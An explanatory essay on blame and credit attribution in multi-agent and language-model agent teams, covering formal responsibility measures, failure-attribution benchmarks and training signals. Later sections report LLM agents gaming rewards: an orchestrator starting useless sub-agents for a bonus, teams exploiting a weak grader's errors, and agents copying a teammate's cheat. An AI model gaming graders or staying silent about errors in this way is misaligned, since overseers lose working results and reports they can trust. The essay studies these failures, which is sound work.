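The measure is useful for describing a system. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a degree of responsibility of 1 is critical, so an engineer who wants a system to survive faults should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the system working.

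It has a serious flaw as an incentive. Suppose the 11 voters are agents, and they vote 6–5 to release a faulty product. Each of the six bears full responsibility. If one of them had persuaded a seventh agent to vote for the release, each of the seven would have had a responsibility of only 1/2, even though the release would have been harder to stop, because two agents would have had to change their votes instead of one.

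An agent could also dilute its responsibility by adding faults of its own. If it writes a second bug that would crash the program by itself, its degree of responsibility for each bug falls to 1/2. Scoring whole agents instead of single acts prevents the simplest form of this. The agent's score is $m/k$, where $k$ now counts all the actions that would have to be different, including those in the contingency, and $m$ counts the agent's own actions in the cause, so an agent with two bugs scores 2/2.

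### Faults held in reserve

The loophole remains for faults an agent was ready to commit but never needed to. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water, and whose policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

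Preventing the first poisoning would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have tried again. Two actions would have to change to save the victim, so $k$ is 2. The second poisoning never happened, so only the first is part of the cause. That makes $m$ 1 and the assassin's responsibility 1/2. An assassin who would have given up after one attempt gets the full 1, so the rule assigns less responsibility to the more determined killer.

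The remedy is to leave the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count. If there are $w$ of them, the score becomes

$$\frac{m}{k - w}$$

and both assassins score 1. An agent can no longer reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. The new rule also takes a weighted average of this score over all the causes of the outcome, where the old one used only the cause that gave the agent its highest score. An agent that appears in many causes had more power over the result, and the average can reflect that.

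The last two rows of this table are not in the paper but follow from its definitions.

| Who would have poisoned the water if the first attempt had not happened | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| The same assassin, at one later chance | 1/2 | 1 |
| The same assassin, at any of nine later chances | 1/10 | 1 |
| A second assassin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a second assassin in reserve, the first one's responsibility is still halved. The second did nothing and gets 0, so the other half is assigned to neither of them. An owner with two agents could therefore lower its total responsibility by keeping one of them ready to commit the same fault as the other.

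### Holding the wrong things fixed

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a different problem in a later version of the Halpern–Pearl test, which allows only contingencies that keep other actions as they really were. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote, and the victim dies. Suppose the antidote went into the water and the poison into the wine. With the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim, so the test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so neither choice could have saved the victim.

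Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties to prevent such results. Counterfactual eligibility lets an action be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative as it had in reality. Actual cause-witness minimality requires that no smaller combination of cause and contingency would also qualify. Their own definition has both properties, while the but-for test has only minimality and the later Halpern–Pearl test has neither. Their definition starts with a smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test, then moves an action into the contingency if its agent would have had different information when choosing it.

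To see how often the standard tests go wrong, the researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two pairs of players bid for prize cards, and in every round the pair with the higher combined bid takes the prize's points. All four players followed fixed rules. The researchers looked for the causes of games that one pair failed to win, using 50 games for each of five deck sizes.

That pair plays 12 cards in a six-round game. In at least half of these games, the but-for test wrongly counted 3 or more of the 12 plays as part of a cause, and the Halpern–Pearl test wrongly counted 2 or more. The Halpern–Pearl test also typically found 4 or more causes that broke the minimality rule. Most of these games had at least 13 causes.

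In the game with the largest shift under each scoring rule, correcting these errors changed the two agents' responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the rule. The typical error may be much smaller. Removing the non-minimal causes, for example, changed the scores under Chockler and Halpern's rule in only 1 of the 250 games. The search also required knowing every player's policy and every chance event, which an investigator of a real failure rarely knows.

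### What the agent could have known

An agent can cause an outcome without being at fault, so Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. They define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

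Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame rewards ignorance if it uses the agent's actual beliefs. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects gets no blame when those side effects kill a patient, so a doctor who avoids reading about them is less likely to be blamed than one who keeps up. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead ask what the doctor should have known. That standard restores the reason to find out, but someone has to decide what a doctor should know.

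Ability can also depend on knowledge. If entering a six-digit code would have stopped a failure, an agent that didn't know the code had a way to prevent the failure but could not use it. Naumov (*Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, 2018) argues that an agent or group deserves blame only if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome, knew that it had one, and knew what the strategy was.

### Groups that could have coordinated

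Judging agents by what they foresaw can also excuse too much. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen sharing a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too. Because each believes his own choice makes no difference, each gets almost no blame, even though together they plainly caused the fish to die out.

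Their solution is to blame groups first. For every group, they consider what its members could have achieved by coordinating, for instance by arranging fines or sensors, and calculate

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the cut in the probability of the bad outcome, $c$ is the extra cost of coordinating, and $N$ sets how much costs count. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value that any feasible plan gives. If the fishermen share no language, $c$ is close to $N$ and the group has little blame. If a cheap system of fines would have worked, it has a lot. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the full group among its members.

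They illustrate this with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone wants the bill to pass, but five members vote no. One of the five believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that every member who applied social pressure, at a cost of 100, would have raised that chance by 5 percentage points. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have been 0.453 higher, at a total cost of 700. With $N$ at 5,000, which reproduces the published figures, the group's blame is $0.453 \times 4{,}300/5{,}000 = 0.390$.

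| The member's vote and beliefs | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| The same, but switching would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| As in the first row, but pressure adds only 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| As in the first row, but colleagues had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| As in the first row, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

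Voting yes lowers a member's blame, as it should. A higher cost of switching to yes also lowers it, so a member can cut her blame by more than a third by persuading the judges that voting yes would have cost her 2,000 instead of 500.

The method also inherits the Shapley value's conflict with performance monotonicity. If coordination has no cost, a group's blame is the largest reduction it could have made in the risk of failure. When the patch game is scaled to probabilities, applying the patch therefore raises agent 1's blame from 0.50 to 0.55, as it does under Mu and Najib's rule.

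Blaming agents only after an actual failure reduces this problem, because the patch also makes failure less likely. Agent 1 then gets blame of 0.55 in 55% of cases, an average of 0.30, compared with 0.50 every time without the patch. But a weaker patch that prevents only 20% of failures still raises its average blame to 0.64, because it gets 0.80 in 80% of cases.

Some writers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared group blame to the flavour of a stew, where no ingredient contributes a definite amount. Courts sometimes avoid dividing blame. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover full damages from any one defendant, who must then try to get some of the money back from the others.

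### Blaming the first error

For teams of language-model agents, researchers mostly use a version of the but-for test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, follows Zhang and colleagues in blaming the earliest decisive error, which is the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step only for runs that a single correction could have rescued, so it has the same flaw as the but-for test. If a run contains both the bug and the wrong setting, each fatal on its own, no single correction saves it and neither agent gets the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns steps to see how the chance of failure changes, and it estimates the Shapley value for steps that interact in this way. The Shapley value would split the blame for the crash equally between the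 two agents.

Choosing the earliest error also protects agents whose job is to catch mistakes from blame. Suppose a planner makes an error at step 2 and a reviewer misses it at step 6. Correcting either step would have saved the run, but the planner's error came first, so the reviewer gets no blame however often this happens. If reviewing takes effort, the reviewer has no reason to do it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) provides an alternative by instructing a language-model judge to break ties in favour of the first point that blocks recovery. That could shift the blame to the reviewer if no agent after step 6 could have fixed the error.

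Repair suffers more when the first error also determines how training treats every later step. OmegaPRM, a method for training a single model to reason, finds the first error in a chain of steps and labels all later steps invalid. This is reasonable if each step builds on the one before, but in a team, a later agent may be trying to fix the mistake. Suppose a database agent queries the wrong table, an analyst notices that the numbers look odd and asks for a new query, and the database agent repeats its mistake. The run fails, and the analyst's request gets the same label as the error. An agent trained on such labels would learn not to point out other agents' mistakes.

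*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes Shapley values for successful runs and a different method for failed ones. One judge decides whether the run is still on track as of a given message, and a binary search uses these verdicts to find the first error. A second judge then labels each later message 1 if it steers the run back towards success and 0 if it goes along with the failure. The model is then trained to prefer a better alternative over the harmful message, with both taken from the same point in the run.

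This would give the analyst's request a positive label. But Yang and colleagues have not tested the method, and its binary search may miss the first error, which it is meant to find. The search is reliable only if a run that has gone off track stays off track. If a repair succeeds for a while and another error follows, the search may return the later error instead.

### When the rule-follower gets the blame

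Judging by outcomes can put the blame on someone who broke no rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a crash at a junction after one driver runs a stop sign. Most of the blame falls on the other driver, who obeyed the law but could probably have avoided the crash by speeding.

They reply that rules also have drawbacks, because avoiding a crash may matter more than obeying the speed limit. An agent judged only by its compliance could let a run fail rather than step outside its role to fix another agent's mistake. The two kinds of blame can also be combined. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the law may consider how far a person departed from a legal norm, which their own definition leaves out.

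Much of the objection's force comes from judging a single crash with hindsight. The law-abiding driver could not have known that speeding would help at that junction, so a test that takes foresight into account assigns that driver little blame. Over thousands of junctions, drivers who speed and ignore stop signs presumably crash more often. A rule that scores policies by their average results would then penalise both habits, even in cases where speeding would have prevented a crash or stopping would have made no difference.

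## Blame when the evidence is uncertain

Applying an attribution rule requires knowing what the agent did, whether the rule scores average results or a single failure. Investigators of a real failure usually have incomplete records and have to estimate this. A rule that gives the right incentive when all the facts are known can give the wrong one when it is applied to estimates.

### A shortcut that pays despite the penalty

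Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that saves it 2 but puts the team's work at risk. The penalty for blame is 5, which looks like more than enough. However, the investigator misses some shortcuts and sometimes blames an agent that worked carefully. Let $p$ be the probability of blame for an agent that took the shortcut and $q$ the probability for a careful one. Taking the shortcut raises the agent's expected penalty from $5q$ to $5p$, so the deterrent is

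$$5(p - q)$$

and the shortcut pays whenever this is less than 2.

| Blame if guilty, $p$ | Blame if careful, $q$ | Deterrent | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes |

False blame weakens the incentive as much as missed blame does, because the incentive depends on how much being careful lowers an agent's chance of being penalised. Starting from the third row, cutting $q$ from 0.2 to 0 has the same effect as raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7. An investigator who accepts weaker evidence raises both $p$ and $q$, which may not strengthen the incentive at all, as the last row shows.

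A larger penalty can compensate as long as $p$ is greater than $q$. In the third row it must exceed $2/0.3$, or about 6.7. But a careful agent then loses 1.3 on average despite doing nothing wrong, and its owner may withdraw it or keep it away from tasks that often fail. With $p$ at 0.3 and $q$ at 0, the same penalty is needed, but careful agents lose nothing. This is a good reason to prefer rules that avoid false blame, even if they miss some of the guilty agents.

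### Blackstone consistency

The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this into a property of blame rules. Let $\beta_i$ be the blame that a rule would give agent $i$ if everyone's policy were known, and $\hat\beta_i$ the blame it gets from the evidence available. The estimated rule is Blackstone-consistent with the original if

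$$\hat\beta_i \le \beta_i$$

for every agent, task and joint policy, whatever the evidence. Uncertainty alone then never raises an agent's blame. The property does not correct faults in the original rule, so a Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value can still be misaligned.

The evidence is a set of plausible joint policies, which an investigator might build from confidence intervals around the agents' recorded behaviour. The guarantee depends on this set containing the true policy.

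The patch game shows how the methods differ. In this game, a quick patch to a broken machine improves the team's result but rules out a full repair. Suppose the records show that agent 2 did nothing, but they don't show whether agent 1 applied the patch, and nobody has tested the machine yet.

| Shapley blame | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If agent 1 did nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| If agent 1 applied the patch | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
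| Assuming the plausible policy with the best team result | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Taking each agent's lowest plausible blame | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounding each term of the formula separately | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The simplest method is a point estimate, which picks one plausible policy and treats it as the true one. If the chosen policy has agent 1 doing nothing when agent 1 actually applied the patch, agent 2 gets a blame of 1 instead of 0. Choosing the plausible policy with the best team result keeps the total blame from exceeding the true loss, but it can still over-blame one agent. In this example, agent 1 gets a blame of 1.1 even if its true blame is 1.

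The cautious version calculates each agent's blame separately, using whichever plausible policy makes that agent's blame lowest. The true policy is one of the candidates, so the answer can't be above the true blame. Finding this minimum is hard in tasks with many steps, so Triantafyllou and colleagues used a lower bound in their experiments:

$$\hat\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S\Big[\min_{\pi} J^*_{S\cup\{i\}}(\pi) - \max_{\pi} J^*_{S}(\pi)\Big]$$

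Here $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight, and $J^*_S(\pi)$ is the team's result if the members of $S$ switch to their best policies while everyone else follows $\pi$. The minimum and the maximum can come from different plausible policies. This is why agent 1 gets only 0.55 in the table, although its blame is at least 1 in both possible cases.

All these methods give agent 1 the same blame whether or not it applied the patch, because the records are the same. In the notation of the shortcut example, $p$ equals $q$. No way of handling the evidence can give an agent an incentive to prefer one of two actions that leave identical records.

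### How the rules hold up

To test how much blame can still be assigned under uncertainty, Triantafyllou and colleagues reused their two simulated tasks, the grid where one agent can override another and the graph where four agents choose between two levels. In this version of the graph, the team earns 1 when two agents are on each level and loses 1 otherwise. The researchers randomly distorted their estimate of the agents' policies, up to a set maximum error, and treated every policy within that distance of the estimate as plausible. With a maximum error of 0.1, the estimated probability of an action could be wrong by at most 10 percentage points.

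Point estimates typically over-blamed an agent, and by more as the error grew. The cautious Shapley value never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as the error grew. A method that assumed the best plausible team result kept more of the total blame but over-blamed some agents. The cautious Shapley value also took longer to compute. In the graph, it needed about 92 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 for a point estimate.

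Triantafyllou and colleagues then made cautious versions of all five rules and measured how far the blame each assigned was from what it would assign with full information. Average participation stayed closest in every comparison. The Shapley value assigned more blame in total, but uncertainty reduced it more, and the Banzhaf index showed the same pattern more weakly. The researchers conclude that rules that assign more total blame tend to be less robust.

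Max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution are exceptions to this tendency. They often assign little blame when a task needs coordination, but they were the least robust of the five methods, and the total blame they assigned fell to zero even when errors were small. The formula for cautious marginal contribution may explain this. It takes the lowest plausible result after the agent's best change and subtracts the highest plausible result without it. If the change would add 0.5 but the team's result is uncertain by 0.6, the difference is negative and the agent gets no blame. This is awkward for a designer because marginal contribution is the only one of the five that always satisfies performance monotonicity.

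A theorem in the same paper shows how estimation error weakens that property. If the estimated scores differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$, summed over all agents, an agent that improves the team's result can get up to $2\epsilon$ more blame than before. An aligned rule can therefore punish small improvements when the evidence is poor. A rule that always assigns zero blame is robust to estimation error, but it does not deter bad behaviour.

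### Finding the faulty agent in a language-model team

A team of language-model agents often leaves a full written log, which can serve as evidence when assigning blame. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests whether a judge (usually another language model) can read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step that caused the failure. Human experts labelled the earliest decisive error in each of its 184 failed runs, and the judge's answer is compared with that label. Of these runs, 58 come from a hand-built team and average 29 steps, while 126 come from automatically generated teams and average 9.

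In early tests, the best reasoning models available were generally less than 10% accurate, according to *AgenTracer*, a method that trains a small model for the task. The table gives some of the strongest results from 2026, as percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
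| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |
| BLADE | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

The first row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long and 63 short runs. At that size, one long run would change the percentage for long runs by 3.6 points, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

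*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and flags the 20% of steps that look least normal. A judge then reads only those steps and their immediate context. With an existing judging method called CORRECT, this filter raised accuracy over the whole benchmark from 62.5% to 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and from 41.9% to 50.0% for identifying the step.

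*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how information passes between agents. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the mistake. BLADE estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, checks whether the agent used them faithfully, and gives these findings to a final judge that can overrule them. Telling the judge only which steps each decision relied on had mixed effects, but adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs used for this test.

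### High scores on injected errors

BLADE did better on much of *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. It found the right step in 57% to 81% of the runs from three kinds of team. To build the benchmark, researchers inserted an error at a known step of each successful run. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept the run only if the error made it fail, so they knew the cause without asking an expert.

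Inserted errors can leave traces that natural errors do not. In 636 of 811 runs from one team, a progress record revealed which step had been altered, and Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that an agent playing text games stopped writing its reasoning after the inserted error. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore identified the error correctly in 310 of 311 runs.

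Judges trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, while GPT-4.1 without such training scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. The trained judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. A developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have chosen them.

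Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural failures. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% accuracy, but on natural failures alone the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. High accuracy on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the failures a working team will produce.

The choice of measure can also hide false blame. On a benchmark called Aegis, where several agents may be at fault, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent in every run. On a common measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule scored 49.2%, even though blaming everyone sets $p$ and $q$ both to 1 and so has no deterrent effect. When only exactly correct sets of agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule scored 1.5%.

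### When experts disagree

Some of the judges' apparent errors may not be errors, because experts often disagree about which steps are faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts were asked to mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code.

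In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one right answer therefore make language models look worse than they are. When they ran each model several times and compared its ranking of suspect steps with the experts' votes, every model did clearly better than chance. Such rankings help with debugging, since a developer can inspect several suspects. They help less with incentives, because if competent experts would blame different agents for the same run, an agent's penalty depends partly on who judges it.

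### Training and replacing agents on uncertain verdicts

Random mistakes by a judge need not ruin a training signal. Suppose a judge finds the faulty step in 31% of 29-step runs, as the DuoTrace combination does on long runs, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other 28 steps. It then blames each of those steps in about 2.5% of runs. More than two thirds of the penalties fall on the wrong step, but over many runs the faulty step still gets the most blame, so the mistakes mainly slow learning.

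Real mistakes in assigning blame are unlikely to be spread so evenly. When Xu and Gao's trained judges were wrong after the change to the reasoning, they always named a step after the true error, usually near the end of the run, when agents often check and report results. Suppose a reviewer is blamed in 30% of failed runs when it points out a problem and in 20% when it stays silent. With a penalty of 5, pointing out problems lowers the reviewer's average reward by an extra 0.5 per failed run. Training would teach it to stay silent, and would do so more reliably with more data.

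*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes building training examples from the first error in a failed run, a method that is vulnerable to both kinds of mistake. If the faulty step were identified correctly only 50% of the time, half of the examples would start from the wrong message.

Replacing an agent after a single verdict is riskier, because the judge's errors can't average out. At 72.3% agent accuracy, a developer who replaces whichever agent the judge names will replace one that didn't cause the failure 28% of the time. Waiting for more failures helps if the judge's mistakes are random. In a team of four where one agent causes 40% of failures and the others 20% each, the judge would name the worst agent in about 34 of 100 verdicts and each of the others in about 22. The gap between two agents' counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so even 100 failures don't make the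 ranking certain.

A judge can also have high overall accuracy while giving most agents no incentive to avoid failures. If the orchestrator causes 70% of failures, a judge that always blames the orchestrator has an agent accuracy of 70%, close to the best results on Who&When, but the other agents' scores don't depend on what they do. A developer should therefore measure $p$ and $q$ separately for each role.

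*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing an automated verdict separately from the final attribution, which a person signs. For minor failures, the automated label can be kept as tentative and used to spot patterns. More complete logs can also improve the automated verdicts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark whose logs include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using these logs.

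## Credit signals that language-model agents learn to exploit

A training algorithm acts on every score it receives, including uncertain ones that a developer could question first. Researchers have found that teams of language models learn to raise several kinds of score without improving the work. One recent study also found that agents copy a teammate's cheat without any training.

### Where the credit attaches

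Most training methods start from one result for the whole run, such as whether the final answer is right. They can give every agent that same result, or they can score individual agents, messages, or the orchestrator's decisions to start other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists a typical way each signal goes wrong.

| What gets the score | Typical signal | How it goes wrong |
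|---|---|---|
| The team | The final result, shared by all | An agent that does little gets full credit |
| An agent | A separate result or grade | The agent learns only the subtasks it can already solve |
| A message | A judge's rating | Messages get longer to collect partial credit |
| A decision to start an agent | A bonus for parallel work | The orchestrator starts agents that do nothing useful |

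Credit for starting an agent is the hardest to calculate. If the orchestrator starts a helper and the run succeeds, the run doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Replaying the run without the helper would show this, but the rest of the run may take hundreds of steps. The Shapley value doesn't apply directly, because starting a helper changes the set of agents. The methods in the survey therefore use bonuses or search instead of estimating what the helper added.

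### Bonuses for activity

The clearest published example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term is a bonus for starting sub-agents, the second rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents finish their assigned subtasks, and the last measures how well the team did the task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the first two terms.

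The first bonus is meant to prevent what Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. An orchestrator with no practice at splitting work does it badly, so if it is rewarded only for the task result, it learns to stop splitting work. Some invented success rates illustrate both this problem and how the bonus can backfire.

| Task | Alone | Split, at first | Split, after practice |
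|---|---|---|---|
| A search through many websites | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| One long proof | 70% | 50% | 60% |

If success is worth 1, the orchestrator at first earns 0.70 on the search by working alone and 0.50 by splitting it, so it never gets the practice that would raise the reward for splitting to 0.85. A bonus of 0.30 for starting sub-agents raises the early reward for splitting to 0.80, which is enough to make the orchestrator practise. On the proof, the same bonus fails the alignment test. Even after practice, the team succeeds 10 percentage points less often by splitting the proof than the orchestrator does by working alone, but splitting earns 0.90 with the bonus, compared with 0.70 for working alone.

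Kimi Team use the name "spurious parallelism" for the extreme form of this, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully, because their number raises its reward. The finish term reduces the benefit of doing this, since sub-agents don't finish impossible assignments. But they do finish trivial ones, so the term can't distinguish useful subtasks from pointless ones.

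A better remedy is to reduce both weights to zero during training, as Kimi Team do. In the example, only the success rates then count, so the orchestrator does best by splitting the search and working alone on the proof. It will learn this only if it still sometimes tries the proof alone after the bonus is gone. The timing therefore matters, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Kimi's schedule is not public and that nobody has a theory for choosing one.

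Training also limits the number of critical steps, which measure how long a run takes, not how much work it contains:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10 steps each, the stage counts as 11. If it divides the same 30 steps unevenly, into 2, 3 and 25, the stage counts as 26. Kimi's announcement of the model notes that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the longest path. In the first example, adding 20 sub-agents that each take one useless step would leave the count at 11, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises padding, although the developer still pays for the computation.

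Kimi Team avoid having to divide credit among the sub-agents by not training them. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as information from its environment. Because the sub-agents never learn from the team's reward, they can't learn to exploit it, but they also can't learn to work better with the team.

On wide searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure of correct and complete items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. Parallel work can therefore help on suitable tasks, but these figures don't show how much each reward term contributed.

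The number of active agents is a poor guide to speed, even when no bonus depends on it. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. They measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much longer the same work would have taken in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work. The result shows that a designer who wants speed should reward time saved rather than the number of agents started. It doesn't test Kimi's training, because all ten models used the benchmark's own framework.

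Using more agents may not improve the result much. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that, on randomly chosen programming tasks, parallel sub-agents multiplied the cost severalfold and raised the final score only slightly.

### Grades from a weak judge

A designer can have another model grade the agents' work instead of rewarding activity. The grader is then the only link between the agents' reward and the real goal. Park's 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested whether the rule for dividing a weak grader's reward affects how much a team exploits the grader's mistakes.

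Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed programming problems in a group chat and submitted code. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked. The researcher ran those tests separately and kept the results out of training. Only the credit rule varied:

- under the joint rule, every agent received the grader's score for the team;
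- under the counterfactual rule, modelled on COMA, each agent received that score minus the score after redrawing only its own contribution;
- under the individual rule, the grader scored each agent's contribution directly.

Park trained each team for 240 steps with five random seeds and then tested it on 50 new problems. The over-reward gap is the grader's average score minus the share of problems the code solved. The ± figures are standard errors across seeds.

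| Credit rule | True pass rate | Grader's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Joint | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| One agent alone | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |

Teams under the joint and individual rules got higher scores from the grader while solving fewer problems. This was easy because nearly all of the grader's serious mistakes favoured the team. Failing code averaged 0.61, not far below the 0.73 for working code. The grader gave failing code at least 0.5 on 40.5% of tasks, but gave working code less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. In its comments on one failed program, it praised the team's discussion and peer review.

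Park had expected individual grades to widen the gap by giving each agent its own score to exploit, but they did no worse than the joint score. The notable result is therefore the small gap under counterfactual credit. Variation between seeds would not easily explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.25. The difference in true pass rates, 0.60 under the counterfactual rule and 0.50 under the joint rule, is less certain.

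The counterfactual rule still uses the grader's score, so it gives agents no direct reason to prefer working code. Suppose the grader gives 0.6 to a plain program that fails and 0.8 to a well-presented one that also fails. An agent's baseline stays the same when it improves only the presentation, so it earns 0.2 more under the counterfactual rule, as it does under the joint rule.

The training method may explain the result. In Park's description, each agent's credit is multiplied by the attempt's score minus the average score for that task, a figure the whole team shares. Counterfactual credits are often close to zero, while the joint score is usually well above zero, so the counterfactual rule may simply have trained the agents less strongly to please the grader. The multiplication also departs from standard counterfactual credit. If an agent lowers the score in a below-average attempt,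 its credit and the shared figure are both negative, so their product is positive and training would reinforce the harmful contribution.

The project used one pair of models, one kind of task and a small test set, and its author warns that the size of the gaps may not hold in other settings. A safer conclusion is that the grader needs continued checking. Zhang treats judges' and critics' scores as proxies unless researchers calibrate them against what happens when an action is replaced. Even comparing Park's grader with real tests on a small sample of programs would have revealed its one-sided errors.

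### Agents that grade themselves and each other

Self-assessment looks even easier to exploit, because the agents that receive the reward also supply the ratings. Li and colleagues, who developed the counterfactual method CCPO, also propose SEPO, which limits the harm from this. The team is again a Thinker and a Solver. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale, and an external check marks the answer right (+1) or wrong (−1).

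An agent's combined rating $s_i$ is a weighted average of its own rating of itself and its partner's rating of it. Its share of the two combined ratings is $w_i = s_i/(s_1+s_2)$. In the basic version, its reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,w_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -1 - 0.2\,w_i & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Each agent therefore receives a reward between 1 and 1.2 for a right answer and between −1.2 and −1 for a wrong one, so no rating can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Two agents also can't both gain by praising each other, because the shares always add up to 1. If the ratings were the whole reward, two agents that always gave each other top marks would receive the maximum reward without solving anything.

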